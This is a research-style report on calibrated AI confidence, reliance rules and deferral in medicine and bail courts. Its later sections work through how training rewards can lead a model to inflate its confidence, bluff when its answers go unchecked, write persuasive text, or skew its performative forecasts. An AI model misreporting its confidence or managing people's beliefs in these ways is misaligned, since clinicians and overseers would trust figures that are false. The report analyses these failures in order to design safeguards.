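### Whether openness weakens the steering

An honest label would defeat its purpose if people stopped following rules they knew were meant to steer them. The philosopher Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available, "work best in the dark". The best-known kind of nudge is a default, the option people get if they do nothing.

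Early experiments did not support Bovens's view. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life care that had a default. They disclosed the default either before people chose or afterwards, when people could revise their choices. The default still influenced what people chose. In 2018, Bruns and colleagues ran laboratory experiments on donations to an environmental cause, with 210 to 333 people in the main comparisons. Disclosing the default did not significantly weaken its effect.

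*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total. People followed disclosed nudges slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If behaviour followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

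Even this small advantage is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias reduced the difference to −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Among the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. Some disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, which may have increased compliance for reasons unrelated to openness.

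A large loss from disclosure still looks unlikely. *When and why defaults influence decisions* combined 58 studies and found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the most pessimistic correction reaches down to −0.27. If the two scales are comparable, a loss of that size would leave more than half of the default's effect. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the same field, also finds consistent evidence that disclosure does not weaken nudges, but describes the methods as too limited for broad conclusions.

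How far this applies to AI advice depends on how the hospital implements its rule. Of the 117 effects that Bruns and colleagues combined, 103 came from defaults, which work partly through inertia. This evidence would be fairly relevant if the hospital's software automatically booked a second reading for every finding below 80% unless the clinician cancelled it. A line of text beside a finding is closer to a nudge that gives people information. The nine available effects for such nudges averaged −0.06 (interval −0.19 to 0.06), so disclosure might weaken them a little.

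Nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. They mostly measured whether people did what the nudge encouraged, but a hospital needs to know whether its clinicians diagnose more patients correctly. A clinician would also see the same rule thousands of times and learn some of the results.

A rule about when to rely on the AI probably loses less of its effect when disclosed than an inflated confidence figure does. In the city-photograph experiment described earlier, people who knew that their AI was overconfident rejected more of its right answers. But a clinician who learns that her department wants a second reading whenever the AI's confidence is below 80% has no reason to doubt the 70% it reports.

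### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who supply an AI system, from deployers, who use it. For high-risk systems, RGPD's online copy of *Article 13* requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must be correct, clear and complete. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output correctly, override it in any particular case, and stay aware that users may follow it automatically or too readily, which the Act calls automation bias.

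Article 14 does not mention calibrated probabilities or a separate rule for reliance, but the two-line display would help a provider meet it. An undisclosed inflated figure seems hard to reconcile with the duty on interpretation, because a clinician who believes the 86% has misread a finding that is right 70% of the time. The clause on automation bias covers only too much reliance, and the radiologists made the opposite error by giving the AI too little weight.

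The Act lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A hospital can therefore set the threshold, but the provider has to plan for that before selling the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A provider could warn clinicians about the bias in the manual, but their workload at the hospital could still leave them no time to question the AI.

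None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in the administration of justice. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit these duties for some products where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

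### What Anthropic's honesty policy covers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a policy that addresses both calibration and steering. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes "Calibrated" and "Non-manipulative" in a summary of its honesty standards. Anthropic says that more specific guidelines for Claude should never conflict with the constitution. A Claude model that reported 86% when its evidence supported 70% would fall short of the calibration standard, even if the higher figure led to better decisions.

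A policy of this kind describes what the developer wants, and only a reliability table can show whether the model's figures are accurate. The policy also covers only the model's own statements, so a company that builds an X-ray aid on the model could still inflate a figure before displaying it. A hospital can guard against this by requiring in its contract that the display show the model's own figure, changed only by corrections that the supplier has fitted to success rates and documented.

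## How people respond to recommendations and to being told the AI defers

Even when a hospital writes a sound rule and labels it honestly, the clinician makes the decision. She may follow the rule, ignore it, or read something into it that the committee never meant. The cleanest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Kentucky's bail courts, where the state added a recommendation in 2011 without changing the predictions behind it.

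### A recommendation added to unchanged scores

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer used a checklist to score the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again from 0 to 24 points. The officer then telephoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not the number of points.

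From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk cases. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The cut-off was a policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had previously released people without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for risk scores below 4 instead of below 14.

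Albright studied about 131,000 cases in two ways. One analysis compares low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law, using high-risk cases to account for other changes at the time. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

The other comparison looks only at cases near the cut-off. After the law, people scoring just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people scoring just above. Not all of that gap comes from the recommendation, because the label also changes from moderate to high at the cut-off, and people just above it more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Only 16% of people scoring 14 avoided money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

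One complication remained. The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so for some judges the label was as new as the recommendation. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the judges who had ignored the levels would have reacted to them like everyone else, then judges had been using the levels in 7.9 / 9.9, or about 80%, of cases. The effect of the recommendation near the cut-off, in percentage points, is then

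*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 · *L*

where *L* is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". *L* can't be below zero, since a lower risk label should not make judges harsher. It can't be above 8.1 either, because 80% of it has to fit inside the 6.5-point gap from before the law. *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which means that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

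Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. The label can have added almost nothing, because judges could already see from the file that these people were low-risk. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame when they follow an official rule, because they can point to the legislature that wrote it. Suppose a judge considers the blame for a release that goes wrong four times as bad as needlessly jailing someone, and that half of the people given money bail stay in jail because they can't pay. She then prefers money bail to release when the chance of trouble is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a release that goes wrong, this threshold rises to 25%. She now releases people with risks between 12.5% and 25%, even though her estimates of their risk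 have not changed.

The data fit this account but don't prove it. Albright's test rules out the possibility that the recommendation influenced judges only by telling them the risk level, but it can't distinguish fear of blame from other motives, such as respect for the legislature. A hospital committee's rule would also carry less weight than a state law. Hausman similarly found that releases from US immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed its release recommendations, but Albright notes that the predictions changed at the same time.

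It is encouraging for a separated system that designers can influence decisions without distorting the figure. But Albright measured how often judges were lenient, not whether they became better at telling who would return to court. Even after the rate of lenient decisions rose 15 points from 31%, judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### The personal cost of going against a rule

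A recommendation that protects people who follow it can also make mistakes worse for people who don't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this effect mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The user chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as ordering a follow-up scan or sending the patient home in the X-ray clinic. Mistakes carry the usual losses, *C*_FP for a needless scan and *C*_FN for a missed illness. A clinician who makes a mistake after going against the recommendation also bears a personal loss, Δ_FP or Δ_FN, which might come from an audit, a complaint, or the sharper regret people feel over a bad outcome they could have avoided by following the recommendation.

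Her threshold for ordering a scan now depends on the recommendation:

Scan recommended: *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN + Δ_FN)

No scan recommended: (*C*_FP + Δ_FP) / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN + Δ_FP)

With both personal costs at zero, each line reduces to the threshold formula from the earlier section. The second clinic counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 20%. If Δ_FN is 2 and Δ_FP is 1, a clinician there orders recommended scans when the chance of fluid is above 14%, but orders scans that go against the recommendation only when it is above 33%. If two patients each have a 25% chance of fluid given everything she knows, including the AI's report, she scans the one for whom the department recommends it and sends the other home, although both are above the clinic's own 20% threshold for scanning.

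A more accurate confidence report would not fix this, since her beliefs are already right. Her decision no longer reflects her private information. For example, if she remembers an earlier scan that makes fluid unlikely, she may still order the new one because the rule recommends it.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving recommendations less often when people are reluctant to overrule them, and adding a neutral "don't know" when the system is unsure. The neutral option tells the user that the risk is intermediate and leaves her free to act on what she knows, because there is no recommendation to overrule. In a simple example, it helps more when users fear overruling the system than when they don't.

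Their analysis also covers systems that show only a probability. A doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test, even though none was given. The upper line of a two-line display can therefore steer people by itself, and separating the lines will not completely prevent that. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding the score in borderline cases can improve decisions overall, despite the lost information. These results come from a model of behaviour, without data on how large the personal costs are or how people react when a system withholds its output.

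### Judges who overruled the algorithm

The harm from people's reluctance to overrule a recommendation depends on how good their overrides would have been. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) measured the quality of overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who saw both a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain.

A judge may overrule a recommendation because she disagrees about the person's risk, or because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers wanted to. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill. To isolate it, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 70% of defendants, they asked how many of the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The records don't show this for people the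 judge detained. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by picking the cases to overrule at random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

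The better and weaker judges had similar experience, politics and demographics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants. The better judges seem to have done better because of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges reacted to noise, becoming more likely to detain people with low scores after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

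For most of these judges, then, a recommendation that was harder to overrule would have improved accuracy, but it would also have prevented useful overrides by the few who made them. A hospital that records overrides and later checks the diagnoses could find out whether its clinicians' overrides help, though it would need many overrides per clinician to tell skill from luck. The bail figures don't apply directly to medicine, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and a radiologist who overrules an AI has the image in front of her.

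### A traffic light beside a chatbot's advice

Overriding the AI helps when its advice is wrong, so a reliance layer could also show people which advice to examine more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a version of this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026). Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the cases.

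Qazi and colleagues compared two groups of physicians who received advice from ChatGPT. The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light beside each piece of advice. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the extra signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

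According to the registry entry that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT had scored 85% on the tests, the light would have been red for an average rating of 80% and orange for 95%.

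This is good evidence that a signal shown alongside the advice can help trained physicians when errors are common. The study doesn't show how much a separate recommendation contributes, because the treated group received a general warning about the AI's fallibility, a confidence figure for each case, and a colour indicating how carefully to look, while the control group received none of these. Any one of them could have produced the 7.6-point difference. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, the study would have needed to give both groups the same confidence figure and show the colour to only one.

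The light also combines the confidence report with the guidance on reliance, which a separated system keeps apart. Its colour depends on a confidence figure and a cut-off, but the cut-off comes from a test score rather than a judgement of how harmful a wrong diagnosis is. The confidence figure averages three models' ratings, including one from the model that wrote the advice, and such an average is not a calibrated probability until someone has compared it with the outcomes. Half the advice was wrong, which makes warnings unusually valuable. The outcome was a reasoning score that covered alternative diagnoses, evidence and next steps as well as the final answer, so the 7.6 points are not a gain in team accuracy and can't be compared with the 5.2 points from inflated confidence.

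### "The model defers to you"

A deferral rule instead withholds the doubtful advice. The calculations in the earlier section assumed that a clinician who receives a deferred case reads it as she would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

The clinicians read cases based on real patients admitted to hospital struggling to breathe. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. Everyone read the first three cases without AI. In the next six, one randomly chosen group saw an AI score for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to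 you" in place of the unreliable scores.

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to defer by hand rather than with a deferral rule. They picked 28 on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. This let them study how people respond to deferral without worrying about whether a rule had chosen the right cases. The table covers only these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | AI output shown, mostly wrong | AI defers |
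|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed, among those present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False alarms, among conditions absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment choices | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Deferral recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the wrong output. The remaining gap in diagnosis, 64% against 66%, was not statistically significant. Seeing the AI's scores raised both groups' accuracy from 80% to about 86% on the other 107 predictions, of which the AI got about 91% right.

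But the clinicians behaved differently than they would have with no AI. When it deferred, they missed 46% of the conditions that were present instead of 39%, a relative increase of 18%. The share of needed treatments they failed to give rose by 35%. Of these two increases, only the one in missed treatments was statistically significant. The clinicians also raised fewer false alarms, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed.

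Whether this matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. On these figures, across 100 conditions that are present and 100 that are absent, deferral adds 7 misses and removes 6 false alarms. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the net effect is only one more error. For the clinic that counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, total harm rises from the equivalent of 378 false alarms to 435, an increase that a committee looking only at accuracy would not notice.

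The clinicians seem to have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the message was neutral and they could not continue until they had picked out the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that a clinician who sees scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia. Another possible explanation is that deferral made cases seem slightly harder, and some research links slower, more deliberate reasoning to more diagnostic errors.

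The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference. The study was also an online survey of about 20 minutes, and clinicians who use a system every day might learn what a missing recommendation means. Still, the result is a problem for the "don't know" option that McLaughlin and Spiess recommend. Their model assumes that a user who gets no recommendation judges the case without distortion, but these clinicians appear to have treated a missing recommendation as further evidence.

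Even a small effect of this kind would reduce the benefit of deferral. In the 1,000-case table, the rule sends 300 findings to clinicians. If knowing that the AI had deferred made them two percentage points less accurate, as the diagnosis figures suggest, they would get six more wrong. Overall accuracy would fall from 85.3% to 84.7%, and the rule would lose more than a quarter of its advantage over the AI alone.

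A separated system could leave the confidence report on the screen and explain the deferral beside it, for example "Probability of fluid: 55%. Below the department's threshold, so this case is yours to decide." The clinician would then not have to guess what a missing prediction means. Jabbour and colleagues did not try this, and it has a drawback, because clinicians would again see the AI's opinion in the cases where it is least useful.

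### Tagged mammograms in German screening

The PRAIM study in Germany tested open tags on a much larger scale, covering 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for further tests.

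The AI sorted the examinations into three groups. It rated 57% of them clearly unsuspicious and tagged these as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For those it rated highly suspicious, it waited until the radiologist had made a decision. If she had found nothing, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject it. The rest carried no tag, so she read them without help. The tags and alerts openly showed the radiologist what the software had concluded without changing any confidence figure, and she remained free to disagree.

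Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 women, and neither did for 201,079. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a 17.6% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The radiologists did not always follow the AI. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. The radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for discussion despite a "normal" tag, and found 20 cancers among them.

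The published counts suggest that the "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. The software also sorted the examinations in the control group, but nobody saw the results. Among examinations it classed as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 when the tag was available and 23 per 100,000 when it was hidden. They sent about 5% for discussion either way. These raw figures are based on 20 and 25 cancers, so chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap. But it would fit with what Jabbour and colleagues saw, and with the shorter time radiologists spent on tagged examinations (a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those without a tag). Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers linked to the alerts, or 78 per 100,000 women.

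PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists used the AI viewer more often for examinations tagged normal, and the researchers corrected for this by reweighting the cases. A placebo comparison found almost no remaining bias. About 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

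The study compares readings that use the tags and alerts with readings that use no AI, so it doesn't show whether tags and alerts work better than a calibrated probability on its own, or than an inflated one. It does show that a system with openly labelled guidance can run in routine care for hundreds of thousands of patients, with better detection and no increase in recalls. The timing of the alert also addresses a problem from the bail courts. The radiologist commits to her own reading first, so the software can't discourage her from looking for what only she might notice.

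Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. On these data, leaving the easy cases entirely to the AI would have missed very few additional cancers and spared many healthy women a recall.

### What partial compliance costs

The 85.3% accuracy in the 1,000-case table assumes that everyone follows the rule. Clinicians working alone are right on 78.0% of the findings, so the rule adds 7.3 percentage points, or 73 correct findings. All of that gain comes from the 700 findings that the rule leaves to the AI, because clinicians decide the other 300 either way.

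Suppose clinicians follow the rule in 60% of cases, whatever the type, and otherwise use their own judgement. They then keep 60% of the gain:

0.60 × 7.3 = 4.4 points

Accuracy falls to 82.4%, below the 83.0% that the AI would reach alone. If a hospital cared only about accuracy, its clinicians would need to follow this rule at least 68% of the time for their involvement to do more good than harm.

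The result also depends on which cases clinicians choose to overrule. The table shows several patterns, using the same invented figures.

| When clinicians follow the rule | Correct out of 1,000 | Gain over clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 853 | 7.3 points |
| In 60% of cases, whatever the type | 824 | 4.4 points |
| With the same number of overrides, all at 85% confidence | 833 | 5.3 points |
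| With the same number of overrides, all at 95% confidence | 817 | 3.7 points |
| Always, except for the 100 patients whose earlier scan they remember | 864 | 8.4 points |

The last row describes someone like the best tenth of the bail judges, who overrule the system when they have information it lacks. Always following the system would be a mistake for such a person. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied were closer to the second row or worse.

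Real compliance may well be lower than 60%. The calculation depends on how often people switch when they would otherwise have decided differently. In Kentucky, judges would have set money bail in about 69 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases, and the law changed their decision in 15 of those 69, or 22%. The German radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts that contradicted their first reading. Applied to the 1,000-case table, those rates would give gains of 1.6 and 3.5 points. Neither setting closely matches the X-ray clinic. Following the Kentucky recommendation meant being much more lenient than judges wanted to be, and the radiologists may have had good reasons to reject the alerts they did.

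Compliance probably also varies from person to person. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong output lowered accuracy by 6 points among physicians and by 21 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners. A rule's average compliance rate could therefore hide junior staff following it when it is wrong and senior staff ignoring it when it is right. To find out, a hospital has to record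 who follows the rule, at what confidence level, and whether they were correct.

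## Where a reward for managing beliefs can return

A hospital whose clinicians follow its rule in only 60% of cases loses much of the accuracy the rule could provide. The supplier may be tempted to fix this by giving the model a small reward whenever clinicians rely on it. Even a small reward changes which confidence report earns the most, though the report might look safe because training would still include the Brier penalty.

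### A bonus for high confidence

Under the Brier reward described earlier, a model that reports *q* for an answer with true probability *p* can expect to earn *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Suppose the supplier notices that people follow higher figures more often and adds a bonus of *k* times the reported confidence:

Expected reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + *kq*

The slope with respect to *q* is −2(*q* − *p*) + *k*, which is zero at

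*q* = *p* + *k*/2

With *k* = 0.2, the highest-scoring report is ten percentage points too high at every level, capped at 100%. A finding with a 70% chance of being right is reported as 80%. This exaggeration adds 0.01 to the average Brier penalty but raises the bonus by 0.02.

A developer who tracked only the share of right answers would not notice the problem. Until reports reach 100%, the model's best expected reward is (*p* + *k*/2)², which rises with *p*, so the model still does best by giving its most probable answer. A reliability table would reveal the problem, because accuracy would be ten points below reported confidence in nearly every row. Recalibration could then subtract the ten points from reports below 100%. But the model reports every finding above 90% as 100%, so a clinician can't tell a 91% finding from a 99% one.

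### A bonus for reaching the threshold

Reliance often depends on a threshold. If the department sends findings below 80% to a second reader, a supplier who earns a fee for each finding the AI handles alone gains only when the report reaches 80%. Let *B* be the bonus for reaching a threshold *t*. When *p* is below *t*, the cheapest way to collect the bonus is to report exactly *t*, which adds (*t* − *p*)² to the average penalty. The model therefore earns more by inflating whenever

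(*t* − *p*)² < *B*

With *B* = 0.04 and *t* = 0.80, the AI reports a finding with a true probability of 62% as 80%, because the added penalty of 0.0324 is smaller than *B*. At 55%, the added penalty would be 0.0625, which is larger than *B*, so the AI gets more reward by reporting honestly.

| True probability | Best report with *k* = 0.2 | Best report with *B* = 0.04 at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 55% |
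| 62% | 72% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 95% | 85% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% |

Tan and colleagues call the expected reward lost by misreporting the miscalibration penalty. Under any proper scoring rule, a model gains by inflating its confidence when the bonus exceeds that penalty. The Brier version barely grows near the true probability, so even small bonuses can reward substantial inflation. Cutting the bonus *B* from 0.04 to 0.01 only halves the range below the threshold in which findings are inflated, from 20 points to 10. Raising only the Brier penalty to outweigh the bonus is risky, because doubling it made models give up on hard questions in the experiments described earlier.

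The sign to look for is a cluster of reports at the threshold that are correct less often than their stated probability. In this example, the AI reports 80% for findings it would otherwise have reported at 60% to 79%. If the true probabilities of those findings were spread evenly from 60% to 80%, about 70% of them would be correct. In a batch of 200, that means about 140 correct findings instead of the 160 expected at 80%, a shortfall that chance would very rarely produce.

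Real training is less exact, so the reports would bunch less sharply around the threshold. Bunching alone is also weak evidence, because a model may simply report round numbers. But if the committee changes the threshold, the supplier retrains the model, and the reports then bunch at the new threshold, the rule has probably leaked into the reward.

The safeguard is to keep everything that depends on the rule out of the training reward and to pay the supplier a flat fee. The supplier then has less reason to reduce the clinicians' workload, so the committee has to account for workload when it sets the threshold.

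### Findings that nobody checks

Even without a bonus, the rule can corrupt the score because it determines which findings get checked. Suppose the hospital retrains the model on its own records, which list a finding as correct unless someone has found an error. If the model honestly reports 70%, the finding goes to a second reader, and the model scores 0.49 on average. If it reports 80%, nobody checks the finding, so it is recorded as correct and the model scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The scoring rule is still proper, but the records it uses count undetected errors as correct findings.

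Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the effect of rewarding an answer without checking it. In one task, small language models judged whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward *r* if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, which a program could check. The answer "correct" earned *b* with no check, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy function correct always earned *b*. If *p* is the model's chance of supplying a valid failing input, honesty about a buggy function has the higher expected reward when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

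Across seven set-ups involving code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with *pr*/*b* above 1. Below 1, models tended to start bluffing unless they improved at the honest task quickly enough. But too large a reward for the checkable answer caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct functions. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could still identify the true answer after the model had stopped giving it.

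A hospital can avoid this trap by checking a random sample of the findings above the threshold and training only on checked findings. In the 1,000-case table, the AI keeps 700 findings, so checking one in ten would add 70 readings to the 300 that clinicians already do.

### Choosing between model versions

A supplier can also reward belief management through its choice of which model to release. Suppose it trains 20 versions with a sound reward, and their average confidence varies by chance around the correct level, with a standard deviation of three points. It tests each version with clinicians and releases the one whose users make the most correct decisions. If these clinicians give the AI too little weight, overconfident versions have an advantage. If that advantage alone determined the choice, the released version would be about 5.6 points overconfident on average, even though reliance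 played no part in the training reward. Building the next 20 versions from that one would push confidence up further.

To prevent this, the supplier can choose the version with the best Brier score and accuracy on known diagnoses, and use clinicians' reactions only to evaluate the rule. The supplier may then reject a version that would have helped clinicians in a legitimate way, for example by being right on the findings they tend to get wrong.

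Simulation can recover much of that benefit. It takes diagnoses that clinicians made without AI, fits the best deferral rule for each version of the AI, and compares the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. A version can't gain by influencing the clinicians, because they never saw its confidence figures. Inflating all its figures doesn't help either, because the rule is fitted separately to each version.

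### Ratings from users

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this training explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. A clinician who rates an answer straight after reading it usually doesn't know whether it is right, and may prefer an answer that sounds sure. If each extra ten percentage points of stated confidence raises the reward from ratings by 0.02, the ratings act as a bonus with *k* = 0.2.

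The developer can hide the confidence figure from raters, but it then learns less about whether people understand the figure. Alternatively, it can wait to collect ratings until the diagnosis is known, which means getting fewer ratings, and later.

Hiding the figure may not be enough when the same network writes both the answer and the report, because training on ratings of one can change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps an honest reporter in a separate add-on to the model's weights. Developers switch the add-on off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change those answers. But if developers later train the main model on ratings, they may change the information the reporter relies on, so they would need to check the reporter's calibration again.

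### Persuasive words beside an honest number

If a developer protects the confidence number but still rewards correct final decisions, training can teach the AI to manage users' beliefs through its text instead. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

A developer can test for this by showing readers the explanation without the number and asking how likely the answer is to be right. If they say 88% when the model's reported confidence is 70%, the wording has the same effect as displaying an inflated number. The developer could then limit the explanation to a short, fixed format, but this may remove things the clinician needs, such as where the shadow lies or what makes the finding doubtful. The test should also not be used in the training reward, because the model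 would then learn to write for whichever readers took part, which was the weakness of the listener-based rewards.

### Reports that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules usually come with the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues work out what happens without that assumption.

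In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the prediction, so the chance of a bank run depends on the published figure. The formula used in the example has three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, meaning that if the newspaper publishes any of these, it becomes the true probability.

An AI that optimises its Brier score would publish none of them. Under the formula, it would do best to announce a 100% chance that the bank will fail, which raises the actual chance to about 95%. Announcing 10% would be exactly right, and the bank would probably survive. But the average penalty would be 0.09 instead of 0.054, because an event with a 10% chance is harder to predict than one that is nearly certain.

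An X-ray report can't put fluid into a lung, but it can affect the record of whether fluid was there. Suppose the radiologist who later judges the finding has seen the AI's figure, and each ten points added to the report raises the chance that she records the finding as correct by two points. Let α = 0.2 be this influence. The best report then differs from the resulting success rate by

α(*q* − ½)

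Suppose a report of 70% would be self-consistent. The AI would get the best score by reporting 77%, but the records would then show a success rate of only 71%. In this case, the hospital can use judges who haven't seen the AI's figure, though this takes more specialist time.

Blinding the judges doesn't help if the report changes the patient's actual outcome, as when a warning prompts treatment that prevents the illness. For yes-or-no predictions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided the report's influence is limited. But these rules penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might learn to report accurately near 67% but not near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness. *Scoring Rules for Performative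 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can also reward manipulation, and offers a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits.

Another approach is to hold the outcomes fixed while the model improves its report, then publish the new report, collect new outcomes, and repeat. The model then isn't rewarded for changing the outcomes. Under suitable conditions, the process settles on a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on where training began, so the newspaper could still end up at 90%.

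### Does separation only move the manipulation?

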